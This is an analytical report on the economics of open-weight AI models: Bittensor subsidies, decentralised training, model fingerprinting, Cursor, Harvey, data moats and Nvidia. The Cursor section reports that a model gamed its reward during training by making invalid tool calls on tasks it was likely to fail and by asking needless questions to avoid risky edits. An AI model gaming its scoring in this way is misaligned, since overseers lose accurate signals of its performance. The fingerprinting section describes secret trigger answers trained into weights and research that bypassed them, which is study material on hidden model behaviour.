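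The last row is a claimed $43 million for the first quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an article from a finance research centre at the University of Cambridge, repeats the figure, and DefiLlama's *TAO* page attributes it to a firm called Canonical Labs. *Bittensor and TAO* found no published method behind it and could not reconcile it with counts for individual subnets. Gaspar's figure of $17 million a year consists of fees for registering subnets and making transactions, which are a poor measure of demand for AI.

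The subsidy is easiest to see at Chutes, which in spring 2026 charged about 15 cents for what would cost a dollar at DeepSeek or Together AI. Wu reports that Chutes paid out 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earned from customers. For every 15 cents it earned, it therefore paid out $3 to $6 in tokens, less than half of which went to miners.

Subsidized prices attract customers, and nobody knows how many would stay if the subsidies ended. *Bittensor and TAO* suggests that some would move to an ordinary host, while others use Chutes only because it is nearly free or doesn't require them to identify themselves. Targon, a subnet that rents out secure computing, has a better record. The analysis put its projected revenue at $10.4 million a year, against $18 million in new tokens, and the AI companion app Dippy moved its whole service there.

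Some investors object to the whole calculation. *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal*, published by TAO Daily, a site that promotes Bittensor, presents an argument by Seth Bloomberg of Unsupervised Capital that critics wrongly treat newly issued TAO as if it were paid directly to participants. Bloomberg is right that it isn't, since under Bittensor's rules participants receive subnet tokens. But that doesn't make the subsidy smaller. In Bittensor's August 2026 figures for Targon, the network allotted the subnet 0.038 TAO per 12-second block, while participants received tokens worth 0.057 TAO at the market price, although they could not all have sold at that price.

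Wu notes that the large cloud companies also subsidised their early growth. Z.ai's shareholders pay for its losses while it grows, but if it succeeds, they own a company with customers. TAO holders have no direct claim on what a subnet earns. Customers' use of Render and Akash, two other computing networks, destroys tokens and makes the rest scarcer. Bittensor has no such mechanism, though Chutes and some other subnets choose to spend their revenue buying their own tokens.

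### Training models over the internet

Tokens have paid for at least one substantial open model. Covenant AI, which ran the Bittensor subnet Templar, trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B on computers supplied by more than 70 independent operators. It published the weights under the Apache licence in March 2026.

Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly over very fast connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team trained one over ordinary internet links. Each participant held a copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps. It then sent the others a summary of its changes, compressed to less than 1/146 of the original size, and everyone applied the average. The software saved whatever the compression left out and added it to the next summary.

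Anyone with the equipment could join, so the system had to detect people who wanted payment without doing the work. A validator applied each participant's update to the model and measured how much the model's errors fell on small samples of text, drawn both from the data assigned to that participant and from other data. An update that helped more on the other data earned a negative score, because its sender had probably copied someone else's work.

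Few hobbyists could take part, since each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with earlier ones on several tests. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Text tokens of training data | Who could contribute computing power | MMLU score |
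|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | Meta only | 65.6 |

This is a technical advance, but Llama 2 dates from July 2023, so Covenant-72B matched a model almost three years old. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per text token, so training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about 5% of the training compute for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

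The training was also cheap compared with the subsidy. If B200 chips run at 40% of their top speed, it would take about 150,000 chip-hours, or around $750,000 at $5 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but Bittensor issues tokens worth hundreds of times as much every year. So the token did pay for an open model, though most of the money went elsewhere.

### Who backs the training projects

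Four projects are best known for training models on scattered computers.

| Project | Largest models | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar | Covenant-72B | New TAO, plus a grant of 2,000 TAO | Its team left Bittensor in April 2026; others run the subnet |
| Nous Research | Consilience, 40 billion; Hermes 4, up to 405 billion | $50m in April 2025, led by the crypto fund Paradigm, at a $1bn valuation of its tokens | Consilience still in training in March 2026 |
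| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-2, 32 billion; INTELLECT-3, 106 billion | Over $20m by March 2025, with Founders Fund leading the largest round | Moved its largest training run to an ordinary data centre |
| Gensyn | Small models that learn in groups | $43m in 2023, led by a16z crypto; a public sale of 3% of its tokens in December 2025 | Entered 2026 without a large model of its own |

Nous and Prime Intellect built their largest models on weights that other companies had published. Nous's Hermes 4 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 began as Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and contributors around the world helped improve its reasoning. INTELLECT-3 began as one of Z.ai's GLM models, which Prime Intellect trained further on a single cluster of 512 chips. Starting from a free model makes sense, but it leaves these projects dependent on the developers they hoped to offer an alternative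 to.

Gensyn has concentrated on a market for training work, which requires a cheap way to check the work. Under its method, more than one supplier does the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverge and repeats only that step. One honest supplier is enough to expose a false result, but the buyer pays for the work at least twice.

According to *Bittensor and TAO*, Prime Intellect, Nous and Bittensor are three serious competitors in this kind of training, and none has a clear moat because each publishes its methods and can adopt the others'. That is a problem for the token holders' claim, since contributors can also work for whichever network pays best.

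### Making a shared model pay

Sentient and Pluralis want to give a model's contributors something they can charge for. Sentient raised $85 million in 2024 from Founders Fund, Pantera Capital, Framework Ventures and others. It publishes weights that contain hidden "fingerprints", which are secret questions that the developer has trained the model to answer in a particular way. If the developer suspects that a company is running the model without paying, it asks the company's service some of those questions. If an unrelated model would give each secret answer 10% of the time, the chance of ten matches in a row would be one in ten billion.

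Each check uses up some questions, because the host can see them and block them next time, so a developer needs a large supply. Researchers connected with Sentient reported in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) adding 24,576 fingerprints to Llama 3.1 8B without making it noticeably worse. They chose answers that were plausible for the model but that it would rarely give. The fingerprints survived ordinary further training.

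Fingerprints are less reliable against a host that is trying to remove them. Several of the same researchers tested ten fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and found ways to bypass all of them while keeping the model useful to customers.

Fingerprints could help enforce a licence like Kimi K3's, but they provide evidence, not a legal right, so they don't resolve the doubt about whether copyright covers weights. Sentient's approach also doesn't allow free commercial use. People can still download and study the model but, like K3, it isn't strictly open source.

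Pluralis, which raised $7.6 million in 2025 in a round led by Union Square Ventures and CoinFund, keeps the complete weights from everyone, including the people who train the model. Each participant holds one slice. To stop anyone from assembling the model by collecting slices one at a time, the software regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between slices. The changes cancel out, so the whole model behaves as before, but slices collected at different times no longer fit together.

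Pluralis tested this on models with 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion parameters. A change every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower to use. Training mismatched slices until they worked together took at least 60% of the text tokens needed to train from scratch. The test models are thousands of times smaller than the leading open ones. The defence also fails if one group controls every slice at once.

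Since nobody can take a copy of the model, its contributors could charge for every use and divide the income. But Pluralis gives up open weights, so outsiders can't run the model on their own machines, adapt it privately or examine it. They can still take part in training and own a share. Commercially, it is a closed model with many owners, and like any closed model it can lose business to models distilled from it.

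### When a team leaves

On 9 April 2026, a month after releasing its model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of running the network alone while pretending to share control, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's three subnets, removed its staff as moderators of their own channels, and timed large token sales to put pressure on the company.

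*Bittensor and TAO* reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend payments alone and said the moderation change had been temporary. He admitted some sales but called them small. Three people must approve changes to Bittensor's software. Many people have repeated the claim that Steeves was effectively behind 38 of 41 upgrades. Anyone could check this on the blockchain, but the analysis found no published audit.

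Dare sold about 37,000 TAO for roughly $10 million. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and the tokens of Covenant's subnets fell by as much as 40%.

Bittensor lost the engineers who knew how to run a large training job, but it could still use Covenant-72B and its training software because both were public. New operators soon restarted the subnet with a 1-billion-parameter model and announced plans for one of about 1 trillion. In Helmer's terms, the network had been relying on Covenant's process power, and the token did not keep Covenant from leaving. Nous Research had also run a subnet before leaving to build its own network.

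The holders' claim has some support here. Gaspar points out that a team that leaves may struggle to take its miners along, since many are anonymous and would have to move to a network with no established token. But Covenant's sale still hurt the people who had bought its subnets' tokens, while Covenant left with its reputation and knowledge.

Steeves responded with a plan to make owners lock up their tokens. Control of a subnet would go to whoever had the highest "conviction", which in the simplest version is:

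conviction = tokens locked × (1 − time passed ÷ length of the lock)

A team that locked 100,000 tokens for a year would have a conviction of 50,000 after six months. To sell those tokens, it would have to let the lock run down, so investors would have warning and another team could take over. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026. It would slow a team's departure but couldn't make its engineers stay.

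### Securities law and crypto funds

US securities law also limits how companies can sell tokens. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* test, people buy a security when they invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A company that sells securities must register the sale or qualify for an exemption. In March 2026, the two main US financial regulators sorted crypto assets into five categories and named 16 tokens as digital commodities, which fall outside securities law. The European Union also classifies tokens by what they do.

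*Bittensor and TAO* predicts that TAO will eventually count as a commodity. But in an April 2026 filing, Grayscale, an asset manager that wants to offer a TAO fund to the public, listed the possibility that TAO is a security as a risk. Subnet tokens seem more likely to be classed as securities, because buyers depend on one identifiable team that takes 18% of what the subnet issues. The more firmly a team promises holders a share of its profits, the more its token resembles a company's shares. But if it promises nothing, buyers have less reason to hold the token once the subsidy shrinks.

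Crypto funds can accept a weaker claim on profits than ordinary venture funds can, because they don't have to wait for a company to list or find a buyer. A fund that holds tokens can sell them on an exchange as soon as any agreed waiting period ends, even if the project has never made a profit. It therefore has reason to check how many tokens exist, how fast new ones are issued, how many insiders own, and whether enough people will want to buy them. Investors, staff and founders received about 41% of Render's tokens and 34% of those of io.net, another computing network. Bittensor reserved none for investors, so the crypto fund Polychain and other early backers had to earn or buy theirs. Fortune (2024) reported continuing fears that Bittensor's token, TAO, was a "memecoin", a token with no use beyond speculation.

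An easy exit is worth less if the market is small. According to Gaspar, only four subnet tokens had large enough pools in May 2026 for a $1 million trade to move the price by no more than 2%. TAO trades much more heavily, but at the price on 2 December all the TAO issued so far was worth about $2.0 billion, and all 21 million would be worth $3.8 billion. If Nous's tokens reached that higher value, they would be one of the sector's biggest successes. Even then, investors who bought in at a $1 billion valuation would make less than four times their money, a much lower return than early investors in Fireworks had.

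Investors can also buy ordinary shares in a company that works on one of these networks. Manifold Labs, which runs Targon, raised $10.5 million this way. Its shareholders own the company, including its customer contracts, while people who bought Targon's token depend on Manifold choosing to share its earnings.

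## Can a data network be the moat?

Founders and investors use "data network" to mean two different things. In a usage loop, a company learns what works from people's reactions to its product and trains a better one, which attracts more people. In a contributor network, people are paid to add data to a shared pool. Usage loops collect data as a by-product of something customers already want, while contributor networks have to find buyers for the data itself.

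### Where usage data goes when weights are open

A coding assistant is an example of a usage loop. It suggests a change to a program, and the programmer keeps it, rewrites it, deletes it or complains. The company learns from each reaction whether the suggestion was good, without paying anyone to judge it.

The maker of an open model sees few of these reactions. People who run the model on their own machines send the maker no data, and requests to an independent host go only to that host. On one day in September 2026, Z.ai could have seen only about a quarter of GLM-5's traffic on OpenRouter. Even for that traffic, a host sees the request and the answer but usually not whether the user kept the answer. The deployer sees all three because the user is working in its product.

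Keeping weights private gives a developer only some of the data on how its model is used. A closed developer that sells access only through a paid interface receives every request, but it doesn't see what happens inside its customers' products. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to run their own coding products.

If an open developer trains a model on exclusive data and then publishes the weights, rivals get much of what the model learned without seeing the data.

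### Cursor

Cursor's coding tool had more than a million daily users when the company launched Composer 2, its adaptation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained K2.5 further in two stages. It first trained the model on a large amount of additional text, mostly code. It then had the model attempt coding tasks chosen to match common customer requests, in simulated versions of Cursor's product, and rewarded good solutions.

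| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, score published by its maker | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own) | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The extra training clearly worked, but the size of the gain depends on the test. CursorBench uses real requests from Cursor's own engineers, which are vaguer than the questions in public tests and need much larger code changes, so it may better reflect what customers experience. But it is also the test closest to the conditions in which Cursor trained the model, so it probably overstates the gain.

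Little of this gain is known to come from customers' reactions. Cursor uses those in a separate process, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In about five hours, the company collects billions of text tokens from current sessions, converts users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights and checks the new version before releasing it. When Cursor compared versions of the earlier Composer 1.5 on live users, the assistant's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A company that repeatedly makes such useful improvements could build a real lead, but they are modest for so much data.

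User reactions are also easy to misread. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid request to one of its tools. The model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. Later it avoided risky edits by asking users unnecessary questions. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Skill in finding and fixing such problems is closer to what Helmer calls process power than to a cornered resource, and a rival with the same data would still have to learn it.

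Cursor built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot, but its data ended up improving a closed model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, agreed in April on an option to buy Cursor and completed the $60 billion purchase in August, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. By then the two companies had jointly trained xAI's Grok 4.5 on trillions of text tokens recording how programmers and AI agents work together, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.6* states that this successor model also used anonymised records of Cursor users' work.

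The price suggests that usage data can be very valuable, but SpaceX was also buying Cursor's model and its access to customers, according to *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst's note for PitchBook (Granda, 2026). Granda thought Cursor's strongest moat was that users could choose whichever company's model worked best, and warned that a sale to SpaceX might end that choice. In September OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor.

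The data had also failed to protect Cursor's profits. In *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Asplund estimates annualised revenue of $4 billion and a gross margin of about −20%, or roughly $1.20 in costs for each dollar of sales. Anthropic, one of Cursor's main suppliers, had launched a rival product, Claude Code, in February 2025, and it overtook Cursor in revenue by the end of that year.

### Harvey

Harvey sells AI software to law firms. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about −50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). This means the cost of serving a dollar of sales rose from about 50 cents to about $1.50. After Harvey updated its AI agents in March, customers used them far more, and OpenAI and Anthropic charged Harvey for that use.

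In August, Harvey introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained further for legal work with help from Fireworks. Harvey's gross margin then turned positive, which required cutting costs per dollar of sales by more than a third. The figures come from unnamed people, who credited both Tenet and other changes in Harvey's use of AI. The other changes may have mattered more, because Harvey called Tenet a research preview and said it still had to bring the research into production.

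Harvey trained its model on synthetic data, public legal material and examples written by paid experts. It used none of its customers' data, though the case is often told as a victory for companies that own their data. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes lawyers, some hired through the data companies Mercor and Snorkel, inventing disputes and case files and grading the model's reasoning about them.

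The main training run used about 1,750 tasks and 150 Nvidia processors for two months. At an assumed $6 an hour per processor, the computing cost about $1.3 million, excluding salaries and the lawyers' fees. On Harvey's own test of long legal tasks, Tenet met every requirement in almost twice as many tasks as the original K3, an increase of 9 percentage points.

A competitor could follow the same route by downloading K3, hiring lawyers through the same suppliers and practising on Harvey's test, most of which is public. Some of the improvement doesn't need training. On a Mercor test of corporate legal work, the original K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it inside its own software, compared with a published score of 58.8%.

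A newer base model can also outperform a customised older one. Moonshot reports on its Kimi website that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran K3 on a version of Harvey's benchmark, and that K3 met every requirement on 26.7% of tasks, up from zero for K2.6. The test used different software and grading from Harvey's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the gain from K2.6 to K3 was much larger than the 9 points Harvey added, and every competitor received it on the same day.

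### The case for the deployer's data

Many investors conclude that the lasting advantage belongs to the company that deploys a model. Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*, an essay in a newsletter by venture investors, argues that the durable moat is the private data a company runs through the model, not the model itself. Open weights make that advantage easier to use, because a company can train a strong model on its own records without sending them to a supplier.

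The best argument for this view is that data outlasts models. A deployer that keeps good records can reuse them with each new base model, as Cursor did when it moved from Kimi to Grok. In the economic model of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a deployer's experience ties it to one family of models. Records that work with any model strengthen the deployer without tying it to the model's maker.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Harvey, has published arguments on both sides. *Fruits of the Walled Garden* holds that access to restricted, regularly updated data is a moat, and cites the legal research company vLex and the medical search company OpenEvidence as examples. An earlier essay, *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019), doubts that most data advantages last.

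Casado and Lauten think the phrase "data network effect" is usually a mistake. Netflix's recommendations improve as more people watch, but viewers don't deal with one another the way telephone users do. Netflix's advantage is therefore one of scale, and the question is how quickly it runs out.

Casado and Lauten argue that data often has the opposite of ordinary economies of scale, because each new useful example is harder to find and adds less. They cite Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs, who studied a customer-service chatbot. Common questions such as "Where is my package?" were easy to collect, but customers asked many of the others only once. Once the collection covered about 40% of questions, more data brought no benefit. Data also goes out of date, so a company with a large collection has to spend more to keep it current.

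### How much more data is worth

A simple rule makes it possible to test the argument with numbers. Suppose a product's error rate depends on the number of examples, D, used to train it:

error = constant × D^(−0.3)

Doubling the data cuts the error by 19% (2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81), and halving the error takes about ten times the data. If a leader with 10 million examples makes mistakes on 5% of tasks, a rival with 1 million would make mistakes on about 10%.

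| Rival's examples | Rival's error rate | Compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.2% | 1.2 times |
| 1 million | 10% | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 20% | 4 times |

Customers would notice the difference between a 5% and a 10% error rate, so a tenfold lead in data is worth having. Whether the lead lasts depends on how fast each company collects data. If the leader keeps collecting ten times as fast, its rival will always make twice as many mistakes, but the gap that customers see will shrink. With ten times the data each, their error rates would be 2.5% and 5%. If instead each company collects another 10 million examples, the lead almost disappears, with the leader's error rate falling to 4.1% and the rival's to 4.9%.

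Open weights shrink the leader's advantage further, because both companies can start from the same trained model. Suppose that model already performs as well as if it had trained on 50 million of these examples. The leader then has the equivalent of 60 million and the rival 51 million, so the rival makes only 5% more mistakes than the leader instead of 100% more. This assumption favours the rival, since a general model may know little about a specialised task. An open model therefore weakens data advantages most in fields with plenty of public material, such as programming.

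The exponent of 0.3 is reasonable for some tasks and too high for others. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found values close to 0.3 for speech recognition and one measure of image classification, but below 0.1 for language models. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI later estimated about 0.095 for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). At 0.1, a rival with a tenth of the data has only 26% more error. However, the language studies measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to the tasks a model can finish.

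Small differences in accuracy matter more in some markets than in others. Casado and Lauten point out that doctors would much rather use a cancer test that is 85% accurate than one that is 80% accurate, and the extra use would supply data to improve the test further. A wrong word in an email suggestion does little harm, so a lead in accuracy attracts few customers in that market.

### Substitutes for exclusive data

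A rival may not need the same data if it can make synthetic data, examples written by a program or an AI model, that is nearly as good. Casado and Lauten describe a start-up with a handful of engineers that used synthetic data to beat two large companies whose decades of records turned out to be poorly suited to the task. Harvey used invented case files in place of documents that law firms would never have handed over.

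Synthetic data works best when the answers are easy to check. A developer can generate millions of coding exercises and keep the ones whose solutions pass their tests. Legal advice has to be graded, so Harvey used an AI model to score each attempt against requirements written by experts. Neither method can produce facts that exist only in private records, such as how a particular patient responded to a drug.

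A product's output can also substitute for the private data behind it, because rivals can use distillation to copy what customers see. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* gives the example of the first ChatGPT, whose helpful style came from specialised human feedback. Users posted so many of its answers online that the style became part of everyone's training data. The market research firm IDC (2026) ranks distillation among the leading competitive risks for companies that sell AI.

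The customers with the most valuable data are often the least willing to share it. Cursor turns on "Privacy Mode" by default for business teams, and this setting prevents Cursor from training on their code. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lets the company train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out, but the change doesn't apply to business and enterprise accounts. Cursor's data also isn't exclusive, since GitHub collects the same kind from its own users.

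If business customers keep their data, the advantage may pass from the deployer to them. Harvey says it wants to help law firms build their own specialised models. A firm that did so would have a model trained on its past cases and could probably take it to another software supplier.

Casado and Lauten make exceptions for companies such as the credit agency Equifax and the legal database LexisNexis, whose sources are scarce or reluctant to deal with more than one buyer. These sources are cornered resources in Helmer's sense. A company that guards sensitive records carefully can also gain access that newcomers don't get. But both advantages depend on keeping the data private, so they are more useful to a company deploying an open model than to a developer publishing one.

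### Paying people to contribute

Contributor networks try to assemble data that no single company controls. Like Bittensor, three of the best known pay contributors in crypto tokens, which they issue before they have many customers.

| Project | What people contribute | Intended buyers | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vana | Their own records, exported from services such as Reddit | Developers who want to train on private data | $25m by September 2024 |
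| Grass | Spare internet bandwidth, which the network uses to collect public web pages | AI developers that need web data | $4.5m by the end of 2023, and more in later rounds |
| Sahara AI | Work such as labelling, writing and reviewing examples | Companies that train or adapt models | $43m in a round announced in August 2024 |

Vana's users join pools that each cover one kind of data. Software checks each contribution and pays for it in the pool's own token, which should gain value if developers buy access to the data. Grass pays people who install its program, which fetches web pages through their home internet connections. It uses home connections because many sites block requests from data centres. Sahara AI pays for completed tasks, much like an ordinary data-labelling company.

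None of the three has to publish accounts like those of Z.ai and MiniMax, so outsiders can't readily compare their sales with what they pay contributors. The number of sign-ups is a poor substitute, since people will join for a free token whether or not anyone wants the data.

Reddit's data sales give an idea of what such data is worth. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so the deal was worth about 82 cents a year per user. Vana's Reddit pool attracted about 140,000 people soon after it opened that April. At the same rate, their data would earn about $115,000 a year, less than 0.5% of the money Vana had raised. A buyer might pay more for exported accounts because they can include private messages, which Google's deal presumably didn't cover. At ten times the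 rate, the pool would earn a little over $1 million a year, or about $8 per person.

Payment also attracts bad data, because a contributor can earn more by submitting copies or machine-written text. Suppose half the submissions are worthless, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 9.5% of the accepted data is then worthless. Requiring a second, independent reviewer to accept the data too cuts that to about 1%, but doubles the cost of reviewing if both check everything. Data companies that pay in ordinary money have the same problem, though they can choose whom they hire. Harvey, which needed qualified lawyers, bought from such companies.

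Consent is a harder problem for Vana and Grass. A person can agree to share an exported account, but not on behalf of everyone whose messages are in it. European law also lets people withdraw their consent, but removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult. Reddit accused Vana of exploiting the tool that lets Reddit users see their own data, and banned the forum where the pool's members met. Websites haven't necessarily agreed to Grass's collection either. In October 2025 Reddit sued four companies, including Oxylabs, which also sells access to the web through other people's internet connections. It alleged that scrapers had got round Google's protections to collect Reddit content from search results.

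A contributor can give the same Reddit export to a second network, and another company can collect the same public web pages. Grass's advantage would have to be the number and reach of its connections, which make collection cheaper, rather than the pages themselves. Established companies already sell access to similar connections.

Buyers can also copy data, so a network may be able to sell to each customer only once, and at a price that falls as copies spread. Fresh data is easier to sell repeatedly, which favours Grass's web pages over an old account export. To limit copying, Vana lets buyers train on data inside protected hardware, so they take away a model but not the records. But if the model's owner publishes the weights, other developers can use what it learned without paying the contributors.

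## Who funds open models without needing them to earn a profit?

Some of the largest backers of open models, unlike Z.ai and Moonshot, don't have to earn back what they spend on them. Nvidia, Alibaba and IBM release models to help sell something else, while governments and charities pay for them as a public good.

### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, drew a business rule from this in *Strategy Letter V*, a June 2002 essay: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditising a product means getting many sellers to offer nearly identical versions, so that its price falls towards its cost. Teece had explained why the owners of complementary assets profit when an invention is easy to copy.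 By Spolsky's rule, those owners also have a reason to make copying easy.

One of Spolsky's examples was Microsoft, which licensed its operating system to any computer maker instead of only to IBM. Competition made PCs cheap, and every PC needed an operating system. Another example was IBM, which by 2002 was spending heavily on open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company, and consulting sells better when software is cheap.

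Giving away a model pays for itself if:

extra spending on the complement × sponsor's share of it × sponsor's gross margin > cost of the model

Suppose a free model costs $500 million to develop and leads customers to spend an extra $2 billion on related hardware and services. These figures are invented, as are the shares and margins below.

| Sponsor | Share of the extra spending | Gross margin | Gross profit | After paying for the model |
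|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 80% | 75% | $1,200m | $700m gain |
| Cloud company | 20% | 30% | $120m | $380m loss |
| Consulting company | 2% | 30% | $12m | $488m loss |

The cloud company and the consulting company could still make a net profit by training a cheaper model or by getting a larger share of the extra spending.

### Nvidia, Alibaba and IBM

The chip maker Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models for free, and people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia processors, owned or rented (Fortune, 2026). In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. At that rate, it earns Z.ai's yearly research budget about every 18 hours. At that gross margin, each $1 billion it spends on models pays for itself if it brings in $1.34 billion of extra sales, about 0.3% of a year's revenue.

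Outsiders can't tell whether Nemotron brings in that much. While processors are scarce, free models may not increase Nvidia's total sales, because it already sells nearly everything it can make. They may have more effect on who its customers are. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, argues that Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few very large customers, who could develop their own chips and reduce its profits. Google and Amazon already make their own chips.

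Nvidia's customer base is broadening. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the October quarter and other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to those other customers grew 195% in a year, raising their share from about 31% to 44%. Open models may have had little to do with this, since these customers include specialist cloud companies that rent processors to closed developers such as OpenAI.

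Nemotron also helps Nvidia design its products. Bryan Catanzaro, one of the executives behind the models, told Lambert in an interview that they are meant to advance research into computing systems and support other developers. By training large models itself, Nvidia can find out what its next processors need to do.

Nvidia also backs closed developers, whose models run on its processors, as open models do. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs by August 2026, which its finance chief, Colette Kress, called "a small fraction" of its expected cash flow. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* quotes Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, as saying, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open."

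Alibaba is more like the cloud company in the table. It rents out servers and sells hosted access to its Qwen models, and in February 2025 it promised to spend RMB 380 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Popular models increase demand for those servers. But a European company that downloads Qwen may well run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers, which earns Alibaba nothing and gives it a reason to restrict commercial use of its largest Qwen model.

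IBM probably gets an even smaller share of the extra spending, but it also spends less on its models. Its Granite models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, small enough for many customers to run on their own machines. IBM sells consulting and software to the companies that use them. RedMonk, whose customers include IBM, argues that a client using Granite is more closely attached to IBM than one using another company's model.

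### Meta's retreat

Meta had a weaker reason to publish its Llama models. It earns nearly all its money from advertising, and someone who runs Llama on their own server doesn't buy more adverts. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing Llama cost Meta little because it didn't sell access to models, and that open models would keep Meta from depending on a rival's closed technology. But any good open model gives Meta that protection, whoever paid to train it, and by 2026 several Chinese companies were publishing strong ones.

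Meta's support for open models faded over several releases. It published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, it published the weights 96 days after the announcement, and it never published those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In spring 2026 it launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model and described it as "not suitable for open sourcing".

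Meta still hadn't published the promised weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer by early September, according to RedMonk.

Meta could easily back out of open models because its advertising business didn't depend on other people using Llama. Companies that had built on Llama could keep the weights they had, but they could no longer count on getting a better version every year.

New sponsors can also appear. About a year after Matt Garman's remark about not giving away expensive models, Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo (Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*). Amazon rents out servers, so it has the same reason as Alibaba to want popular models.

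### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that Hugging Face had annualised revenue of about $150 million, so the price was about 86 times revenue. Investors in Fireworks had paid 17.5 times revenue two months earlier.

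The $12.93 billion includes up to $1.0 billion in shares meant to keep Hugging Face's staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Shareholders get about $11.9 billion, which is 79 times the company's revenue and 2.6 times its 2023 valuation. That is nearly the $12 billion exit that the hypothetical $400 million fund needed from a company in which it held 10%.

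Hugging Face earns money from paid accounts and hosting services. Its moat is a network effect, since developers publish models where people look for them, and those models attract more people to the site. Huang (2026) counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The company's free Transformers software, which many programmers use to run models, downloads them from the site by default.

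The models on Hugging Face don't have this protection, since a company can switch from Qwen to DeepSeek and download it from the same site. Hugging Face's own protection isn't absolute, because developers can publish the same weights elsewhere. Many Chinese developers also use ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs.

Hugging Face's moat hadn't produced much income. Its revenue was about $8 a year per user, and charging much more might have driven users away. The site is probably worth more to a company that sells a complementary product. Nvidia would recover the purchase price from about $17 billion of extra processor sales, less than 4% of its current yearly revenue. The price therefore reflects the site's value to Nvidia, and Hugging Face might not have reached that valuation by going public on its own.

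Investors reacted mostly favourably. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune that there was "a scarcity in the Hugging Face asset", and Morningstar's *Nvidia* called the deal financially immaterial but strategically useful. Nvidia earns $12.93 billion in net profit about every 18 days. Fortune also suggested that Hugging Face could sell hosted access on spare cloud capacity that Nvidia had guaranteed to pay for.

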